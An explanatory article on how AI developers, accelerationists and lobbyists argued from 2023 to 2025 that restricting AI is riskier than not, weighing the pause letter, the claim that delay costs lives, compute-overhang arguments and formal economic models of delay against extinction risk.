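# How AI developers and accelerationists argued that restricting AI is the riskier path, 2023 to 2025

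## What a risk-risk argument claims, and which restrictions were in dispute

Between 2023 and 2025, leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, a loose movement of pro-technology writers and the industry's lobbyists argued that restricting AI would do more harm than it prevented. Some said that delay would lead to deaths that AI-assisted medicine might prevent, and others that a pause would make later progress more sudden and therefore more dangerous. Others argued that American restraint would let China take the lead, or that safety rules would protect the largest companies from their rivals. Many supporters of regulation rejected these claims, and some accused the companies of choosing arguments that suited their interests, regardless of the evidence.

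In this debate, a restriction could be anything that limits the development or release of AI, from a requirement to file reports with a government office to a worldwide halt. A sound argument against a halt may therefore give no reason to oppose a reporting requirement.

### The form of the argument

A risk-risk argument is an argument that a measure against one risk creates or worsens another, which may be larger. Its vocabulary comes from older disputes over pollution, drugs and road safety. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), the risk analyst John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener called the danger that a measure aims to reduce the "target risk", and the danger that it creates or worsens the "countervailing risk". Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) uses aspirin as an everyday example. Aspirin relieves a headache, but it can upset the stomach or, far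 more seriously, bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver. Doctors call harm that comes from treatment "iatrogenic", and Wiener argued that governments also cause iatrogenic harm.

Airbags are one of Wiener's public policy examples. By 1997, according to US government figures, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The driver's bag therefore saved about 79 people for each one it killed, and the passenger's bag only about five. Besides keeping or removing airbags, engineers could weaken them, which would save some children but lose some adults, or design a "smart" bag that was safer for both. Wiener calls a change like the smart bag "risk-superior", and still recommended such changes two decades later in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020).

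Graham and Wiener also sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. In their scheme, as Esty (1996) describes it in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of their book, a new harm of the same type to the same people is a "risk offset", while a different type of harm to different people is a "risk transformation". The industry's arguments spread across this range. If a pause leads to a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capability later, that is an offset, and one could in principle compare the danger before and after on a single scale. If a rule against AI catastrophes means that patients wait longer for a cure, or that China gains a military advantage, the harms differ in kind. Better data would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid the other.

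Two other writers supplied ideas that recur in the AI debate. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that a society which permits nothing new without a guarantee against error stops learning and ends up less safe. In *Searching for Safety*, however, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) to strong forms of the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act on a possible danger before the evidence is in. He argued that because every course of action carries risks, such a rule forbids them all, including doing nothing.

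Sunstein's objection applies to both sides. Somebody who opposes every AI rule because it might do harm is applying the strong precautionary principle to regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, criticizes opponents of regulation for using scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. That criticism is fair against anyone who demands proof of the target risk but not of the countervailing risk. But the effects of regulation are uncertain too, and a supporter of precaution has to account for that.

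People have suspected the motives behind this method for as long as it has existed. Esty reported that environmentalists saw some proposals for risk analysis as disguised deregulation, and he thought they had reason to. The Contract with America, the Republican programme of 1994, would have required an analysis under 23 criteria for any rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Esty still wanted environmentalists to adopt the method rather than leave it to their opponents. Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and warned that people exaggerate some of the tradeoffs they claim. So making a risk-risk argument is not evidence of either good or bad faith.

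### The comparison as a formula

A restriction is worth having if the fall in the target risk exceeds the rise in countervailing risks plus the benefits lost:

ΔT > ΔC + B

ΔT is the fall in the target risk, ΔC is the rise in countervailing risks, and B is the value of the benefits that the restriction delays or prevents. Each risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The formula extends Wiener's rule, which is to maximize ΔT − ΔC. B is a separate term because a rule's cost does not determine how dangerous its side effects are.

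Only the change in risk counts. Wiener gives the example of workers who remove asbestos from buildings, where the relevant figure is how much more dangerous their job is than the one they would otherwise have had. Similarly, if China would have caught up with the United States by some date anyway, an American restriction is responsible only for how much sooner that happens. Losses are also easy to count twice. If a patient dies for lack of a drug that AI would have helped to design, the death can go under B or ΔC, but not both.

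A more serious problem is that the comparison counts side effects only on the right-hand side. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts of this school look for the bad side effects of regulation and ignore the good ones, which tilts their results against regulating. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts, for instance, cleaned the air as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. If A stands for such side benefits, the comparison becomes ΔT + A > ΔC + B. In the case of AI, a security rule meant to stop criminals from stealing a powerful model also makes the model harder for a rival state to steal, and anyone who opposes the rule for fear of China should count that in its favour.

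These quantities depend on the specific restriction. A worldwide pause on training new models would hold back everything useful that the next models would do, for as long as it lasted, and would reward any country or company that cheated, so B and ΔC could both be large. A duty on developers to report the results of their safety tests to a government would take some staff time, but it would hardly delay a new medicine, and a Chinese laboratory would gain next to nothing from it. An argument that defeats the pause therefore does not count against the reporting duty, though the duty still needs its own justification. If officials file the reports and never read them, ΔT is about zero and even a small burden is too much. An opponent may reply that reporting is a first step towards a pause. That could be true, but it is a separate causal claim that needs evidence.

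### The five checks

Nobody in the AI debate had reliable numbers for this formula. The target risk included events that have never happened, and estimates of the countervailing risks depended on guesses about foreign governments and future inventions. Readers can still judge how much of the analysis a speaker did by asking five questions, the five checks.

1. Does the speaker state the causal link from this restriction to the harm? Rascoff and Revesz distinguish direct links from indirect ones. Workers who strip asbestos out of a school put fibres into the air, and the link is plain. A strict fuel-economy standard costs lives by a longer route: it makes large cars dearer, buyers turn to smaller cars or keep their old ones, and more of them die in crashes. Long chains can hold (a federal appeals court faulted the US road-safety agency for not considering this one properly), but every step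 is a place where the argument can break.

2. Does the speaker cite evidence? The White House office that reviews federal rules, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, wants agencies to document their data and assumptions well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the result. That is too much to ask of a speech or a blog post. It is reasonable to ask for something that a reader could look up.

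3. Does the speaker compare the size of the harm with the target risk? When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on ozone, a component of smog, challengers pointed out that ozone near the ground also screens people from ultraviolet light, so that cleaner air might mean more skin cancers and cataracts. A court ordered the agency to consider the point. The agency did so, and in 2001 judged the harm negligible beside the health gains, though some economists thought that it had given the evidence too little weight. The comparison can also go the other way. Less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, but a chapter of *Risk versus Risk* concluded that the extra waterborne disease would probably outweigh the gain.

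4. Does the speaker consider a milder version of the rule? The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells agencies to compare the rule they prefer with a stricter and a laxer one, and to analyse distinct provisions separately. If the trouble with a bill lies in its liability clause, that is a reason to rewrite the clause, and only a reason to reject the bill if the rest cannot stand without it.

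5. Did the claim make a prediction, and did it come true? Many predictions took the form "if this passes, then companies will leave". Where the measure never took effect, nobody can score the prediction directly, and "untested" is the right verdict. Wiener ran into the same difficulty with the record of regulation as a whole, since nobody can observe the history in which the rules were different.

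A claim can fail all five checks and still be true, because the checks measure how well a speaker supported it. They apply equally to advocates of restriction.

### The speakers and the disputes

Three groups made most of the arguments against restriction. The first was the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These leaders disagreed, and the same person often supported one restriction and opposed another. The second was accelerationists, who hold that AI should develop as fast as possible. They included the online movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared in October 2023. The third was the industry's lobbyists, who worked for individual companies, investors and trade associations such as TechNet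 and the Chamber of Progress. The groups overlapped. For example, Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in AI companies and lobbied on AI policy.

The first dispute was over a temporary halt proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The institute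 later counted more than 31,000 signatures, but the pause never took place.

The pause proposed in the letter would also have left existing products and most AI research alone. The letter called for milder measures as well: new regulators, tracking of very large stocks of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Each of these has its own ΔT and ΔC, so showing that a six-month pause would backfire does not show that audits, for example, would too.

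The letter's defenders do no better on the checks than many of their opponents. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. The answer gives no source and no estimate of how far behind those countries were. It also doesn't address what would happen if the pause lasted longer, although the letter asked for "at least" six months and the institute expected the accompanying reforms to take longer than that.

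Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement that far more of the industry could sign. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's press release, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, while Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement contains no restriction. In the terms of the formula, the signatories agreed that the target risk was large but took no position on how far any particular law would reduce it or what else that law would do. An executive could sign it and oppose a licensing bill the next month without contradiction, but would find it harder to dismiss the target risk as a fantasy later.

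The disputes that followed were mostly about legislation.

| Date | Dispute | Measure at issue |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | None: a declaration about the target risk |
| 2023 to 2025 | EU AI Act (in force from August 2024) | Duties that rise with the risk of an AI system, and separate duties for makers of general-purpose models |
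| February to September 2024 | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety duties for developers of the largest models |
| May to December 2025 | Federal attempts to block state AI laws | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July; then an executive order in December |

In the 2025 dispute, the industry was asking for a new measure rather than opposing one. It wanted federal preemption, which overrides state laws and so binds legislators, not developers. The target risk was that a "patchwork" of differing state laws would slow American companies down. The countervailing risk was whatever harm those laws would have prevented, and the five checks apply in the same way. By then, critics of deregulation had their own risk-risk argument. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a country that drops its safety rules to gain an advantage over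 rivals ends up giving them the same dangerous capabilities. Here the target risk is the loss of national advantage, and the countervailing risk is the spread of those capabilities.

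## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

If AI is going to cure diseases, anything that delays it lets some people die who would otherwise have lived. This reasoning is sound, and in the formula the deaths belong under B, the benefits that a restriction delays. But using the argument against a particular rule requires rough estimates of how many deaths AI would prevent and how much of the delay the rule would cause. Marc Andreessen, who made the best-known version of the claim, gave neither estimate.

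### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Andreessen set out the benefits of AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay he published on 6 June on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen promises that AI will produce new medicines, cure all diseases and reduce deaths in war, since commanders with AI advisers will make fewer mistakes. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

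Andreessen extrapolates from a social science finding that more intelligent people do better on almost every measure, including health and longevity. He argues that machines that add to human intelligence should therefore improve all of these things further. But the finding concerns differences between people, so it can't be used to estimate how many heart attacks a language model would prevent. The closest he comes to medical data is a link to a news story about chatbots that answered patients with more empathy than doctors did. In his notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected in particular to the passage on war, arguing that states at war often want to kill a great many people and that better information would help them do it.

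Andreessen made the stronger claim in October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as causes of death that AI can fix, but gave no figure or study for any of them. The manifesto offers a reading list "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". His main precedent is nuclear power, which he thinks the precautionary principle held back with enormous harm, but he does not estimate that harm in lives either. Calling the deaths murder adds no evidence, and the same charge would apply to a drug regulator who asks for one more trial.

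*Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who wrote the manifesto, and that Andreessen was due at Schumer's next forum on AI eight days later.

A writer for Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question is fair, because the pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a laboratory could have kept using a specialized program to study proteins. But if the large medical gains will come from general-purpose models, a pause on those models would delay the gains whether or not anyone intended it.

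Andreessen had already answered the second question in June, when he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control. If he is right, restricting AI does nothing to prevent extinction, and even a small loss of medical benefit counts heavily against it. His argument therefore depends much more on dismissing the risk of extinction than on his claims about medicine. He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thought existing criminal law and AI-based defences could deal with them. He considered China winning the AI race the greatest danger.

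The first two names on the manifesto's reading list are accounts from the e/acc movement. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced the movement in May 2022. (Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.) That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They hold that the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture more energy, such as life and intelligence, and that capitalism is another form of intelligence, which directs resources to where they are useful. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that over-regulating a technology suppresses variation, which makes a civilization slower to adapt.

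The two writers make a risk-risk argument when they warn that holding civilization in its present state would lead to "catastrophic failure", but the argument isn't about saving lives. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains no medical evidence and professes no particular allegiance to biological life. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem. The comparison is rude, but it exposes a gap in the argument, because even if physics favours some future, it doesn't follow that anybody should help to bring it about. Andreessen adopted the movement's enthusiasm for speed and added a humanitarian claim that its founders had not made in the post.

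### Amodei's forecast, and what medicine had to show

Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of Anthropic, which supports some regulation, made a much more careful case for the medical benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work unaided for weeks and direct laboratory experiments. He predicts that such a system would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

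Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of talented people make these discoveries, often several each, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it. Amodei therefore infers that more intelligence would produce more such discoveries, perhaps ten times as many. He doesn't expect a hundred times as many, because cells take time to grow, animal and human studies take months or years, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

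From this he derives a list that includes an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, a drop of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology", but a biologist could dispute each step, which nobody could do with the manifesto.

Amodei's complaints about regulation in these passages concern clinical trials. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines against COVID, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two. If that is right, a government could bring cures forward by reforming trials while keeping every safety test on AI models. His medical forecast contains no argument against such tests. He introduces the essay by describing AI's risks as the only obstacle to a good future, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he says the essay described a world that had already dealt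 with those risks.

It is too early to judge the forecast, which covers up to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026, so the forecast cannot fail before about 2036. By late 2026 AI had already contributed to medicine. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo.

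These are good results, and they show that AI can help patients. But all of them came from specialized systems and none is a count of deaths prevented, so they don't establish how many patients would die if a developer had to delay its next general-purpose model by three months.

### What a year of delay would cost

One can at least see what the missing numbers would have to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that some future AI would cut mortality by 10%, and that a restriction makes it arrive a year later. Then 6.2 million people die who would have lived longer. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a restriction that lowers the chance of everyone dying by p saves, on average, p × 8.2 billion lives. The two sides balance when

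p = (62 million × 10% × 1 year) ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00076

which is about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% should accept the delay if it removes more than about 1.5% of that risk. Somebody who puts it at 0.1% should accept the delay only if it removes three-quarters.

The answer moves a long way with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

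| Assumption changed | Loss from the delay | Fall in extinction risk that balances it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% lower mortality, one year's delay) | 6.2 million lives | 0.076 |
| AI cuts mortality by 1% | 620,000 lives | 0.0076 |
| AI cuts mortality by 50% | 31 million lives | 0.38 |
| The rule delays the benefit by one week | 119,000 lives | 0.0015 |
| Life-years: 10 gained per death prevented, 40 lost per person in an extinction | 62 million life-years | 0.019 |
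| Extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives | 6.2 million lives | 0.0057 |

Counting life-years favours restriction in this example because most people who die in a given year are old, while an extinction would also kill the young. A cure for ageing would not reverse this if the restriction only postponed the cure. A person who died just before it arrived would lose centuries of life, but so would everyone killed in an extinction. The losses on both sides would grow together, and the answer would go back to about 0.08.

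The most important question about a bill is probably how long a delay it would cause. A one-year pause might delay medical benefits by a year, but a duty to report test results might delay a model by only a day, or not at all if staff write the report while training continues. On these assumptions, a day's delay would still mean 17,000 more deaths. The delay to patients also shrinks if another company releases an equally good model on schedule. Opponents of a bill who cite the deaths from a year's delay therefore need to show that the bill would delay the benefits by that long.

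Nobody has measured how far any safety rule lowers the chance of extinction, so supporters of restriction cannot assume that a rule would achieve even a fall of 0.08 percentage points. Some rules may not lower the chance at all, and a rule that does nothing for safety is not worth even a week's delay. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, which count in favour of restriction if a rule would prevent them.

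### Formal models of delay

Economists have modeled the same tradeoff, and they disagree mostly about what society learns while it waits. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman considered a technology that raises productivity across many sectors but might cause a disaster, after which some sectors could not return to the old methods. Society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming as time passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology calls for slower adoption, the opposite of what Andreessen's argument would suggest. However, their analysis covers the use of AI in particular sectors, not a halt to training new models.

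Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the result depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they discover harms only by watching people use AI, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can withdraw the technology afterwards. This is close to Wildavsky's point about trial and error. Trial and error works well for a diagnostic program that misreads scans from one kind of machine, since a hospital can notice the problem and switch the program off, but it works badly for an error that nobody survives.

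In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighed economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his basic model, AI raises consumption at a rate g each year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, reaches g/δ. Jones starts that value at 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

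How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, it takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off somewhat faster (a curvature of 2 in the usual formula, where the logarithm has a curvature of 1), they stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Rich people gain little from more goods and would lose a great deal by dying. They do still want to live longer, so the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI also reduces mortality, as Bostrom notes in a summary of this work. The medical argument is thus a stronger reason to take risks with AI than the promise of wealth, which supports Andreessen's case, although he did not make the argument in this form.

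Bostrom's own paper goes furthest in that direction. He is best known for his warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but here he compares it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have on average 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

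(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. This startling figure depends on two assumptions. One is the length of life gained: if people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33%. The other is that the alternative is never to build superintelligence at all, which is a much larger restriction than most of those in dispute between 2023 and 2025.

Bostrom's results are less dramatic when he allows for delay. If the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best in his model. At higher risks it is better to wait, typically for less than ten years. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting the future by 3% a year tends to lengthen the wait, as does aversion to gambling with one's life. In a more detailed version, safety researchers learn most quickly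 once they have the finished system to study, so the best course is often to finish it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The paper is the most favourable to speed of the four, but it still gives a reason for somebody to have the power to stop a launch.

The model also considerably overstates how many people would die during a pause of a year or two. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year before launch, and that chance has to be one in 40 to produce 40 years of remaining life. Among 8.2 billion people, this means 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million in his own figures. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die in that year and so miss a successful launch. At a 20% risk, the reduction needed is about 2 percentage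 points a year with the model's death rate, but only about 0.6 with the real one. The difference narrows over a long wait, as the people now alive grow old.

The larger omission, future generations, is deliberate. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had meant to include them but left that analysis out for length, and that a final judgement would have to consider them. He had argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström still read the 2026 paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

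Bostrom does not claim that his results settle any policy. His models assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date, whereas governments have only laws and treaties, which may fail or backfire. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In one, chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances more suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends.

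## The claim that a pause makes later progress more dangerous

Some opponents of a pause share its supporters' fear of AI. They argue that a halt would lead to the same dangerous systems later, with less warning before they arrive.

In this argument, a government or an agreement among companies stops developers from training larger models. The ban covers training but not hardware, so chip makers keep improving and selling their chips. Computing power that nobody may use for training builds up, creating a "compute overhang". When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models far larger than their last ones. Capability then rises within months as much as it otherwise would have in years, and safety researchers never get to study the models that would have come in between.

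### OpenAI's version and Belrose's

OpenAI made a short version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than people. It preferred a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one, so that people and institutions could adapt while the stakes were low. It also thought that a slow "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and much more powerful successors, would be easier to make safe. AGI could come soon or late, and takeoff could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", because an early start would leave less of a compute overhang and coordination seemed easier on short timelines.

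Altman offered no figures for the overhang, and he did not use it to argue against every restriction. In the same post, he supported outside audits before release and said that the most advanced projects may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Such a limit would also create an overhang if chip production grew faster than the limit allowed, so OpenAI presumably thought a steady limit less dangerous than a stop followed by a restart.

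Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, made a much fuller case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023). She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that does not do what its makers intend) came from sudden jumps in capability. Researchers make AI safer by testing a system, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, and a jump afterwards would leave them little time to fix anything. She added that a realistic pause would leave out some countries, so the least cautious researchers would move abroad or work in secret.

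Belrose cited the trend in graphics chips from 2006 to 2021, when performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause. But the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, and in six months the gain would be about 15%. She acknowledged that lifting a pause gradually would shrink the jump, but doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule.

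Her historical evidence is weaker. She compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced mostly theory that misled the field. But researchers during a pause would still have GPT-4, far more than they had in 2019. Belrose also found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned than it was, and took this as a sign that safety work was keeping up. The security failures at OpenAI in 2026 make that optimism harder to share, but they also support her point about testing because they involved models far stronger than GPT-4.

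### The size of the jump after a two-year pause

How much would capability jump after two years? Three things normally grow together: the performance that a dollar buys, the money that developers spend on their largest training run, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Multiplying them gives the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would have produced an equally good model with the old algorithms:

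J = (h × s × a)²

Here h, s and a are the yearly growth factors for chips, spending and algorithms, and the square covers two years. Belrose's trend gives h = 1.32. The spending figure, s = 2, is an assumption, but a cautious one compared with the historical rate of three given by one defender of the overhang argument. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a = 6. With these values, effective compute grows about 16-fold in an ordinary year and 250-fold in two.

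If all three kept growing during the pause, the first model afterwards could use the full factor of 250. The table also shows the results if companies stop investing in chips, which sets h and s to 1, and if algorithms improve only twofold a year because researchers cannot test ideas on large models.

| During the two-year pause | Jump in effective compute | Ordinary progress that arrives at once | Net delay to later models |
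|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms continue as before | 250 times | 2 years | None |
| Chip investment stops, algorithms continue | 36 times | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| Chip investment continues, algorithms slow down | 28 times | 1.2 years | 10 months |
| Chip investment stops and algorithms slow down | 4 times | 6 months | 18 months |

The last two columns always add up to two years, so the larger the jump after a pause, the shorter the delay. A pause that causes the full jump does not delay AI. An opponent who says that a pause would both set AI back by years and release all the missing progress at the end is counting the same two years twice.

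In the table's first row, safety researchers gain 24 months with existing models and lose 24 months with newer ones, which leaves them worse off if they learn more from newer models. In the last row they lose only six months with newer models, so the pause does harm only if a month with those models is worth more than four with the old ones. This assumes that the jump is instantaneous. In practice developers would need time to install chips, fix failed training runs and learn to use the larger scale, and every month they spend doing so reduces the loss.

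Much depends on whether investment in chips would continue during a pause. Defenders of a pause point out that AI developers are among the chip makers' most important customers, and that few investors would pay for factories to supply a banned industry. Defenders of the overhang argument reply that companies would still buy chips to run the models they already sell, and that graphics chips have other uses. Both effects seem real. A pause of a few months would hardly change plans for a chip factory, but one that investors expected to last ten years would change them greatly. Those investors would probably also be less willing to double their spending on training every year, as the first row requires.

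### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

If overhang is common, it should have happened before. In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for examples and summarized his answer as "No" in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He searched the group's 21 case studies of sudden technological progress and a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of different technologies, several hundred graphs in all. He was looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back towards the trend, driven by an input that had kept improving.

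The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years. Speeds still did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Heninger also noted that few people spend much money on very fast cars. With more at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

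Other cases looked like an overhang but were not caused by a restriction. The capacity of optical fibre, for example, stalled and then caught up because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was a restriction, but Heninger could find no comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. He also considered nuclear power, whose American advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs by a factor of ten. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extrapolate the falling costs of the 1960s to the present and expect a much larger cut.

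One reader asked why the answer was "No" when the speed record fitted the pattern. Another saw nuclear power as a clear example of overhang, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors but hardly anybody has built them. A third suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped the great powers from building new battleship fleets. Aircraft improved while it was in force, and after it collapsed the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger looked into this and found a possible catch-up in the American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the others. He came to distrust the data, and thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the danger of war.

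Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Heninger was looking for growth that returns to its old trend, but a jump could outrun safety work without going that far. His search also had few chances to find such a return. He used several hundred graphs but does not say how many showed a technology that stopped for an outside reason and then restarted freely, which is the number that matters. A commenter on AI Impacts added that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. So the study is good evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, which is roughly how Heninger used it, though he still thought overhang plausible enough to worry about.

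He explains that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, biologists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension the following year. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return, and it reduces demand for the input that is supposed to pile up.

### The claim that enforcement leads to tyranny

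If bans tend to last, a pause may never end and so cause no jump. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, considered that possibility in the online debate that Belrose also wrote for. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One precedent he cited was Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was supposed to last three months but became part of the country's exit from nuclear energy. He thought overhang could even prolong a pause, because governments would be afraid to end it if they foresaw a jump.

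Barnett argued that a very long pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich and training would keep getting cheaper. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, and by one estimate, the compute needed for a given result in image recognition was halving every nine months. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but if advanced AI could eventually run on ordinary machines, they would have to watch everybody who owned one and suppress research papers as well. Belrose accepted this conclusion and warned that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

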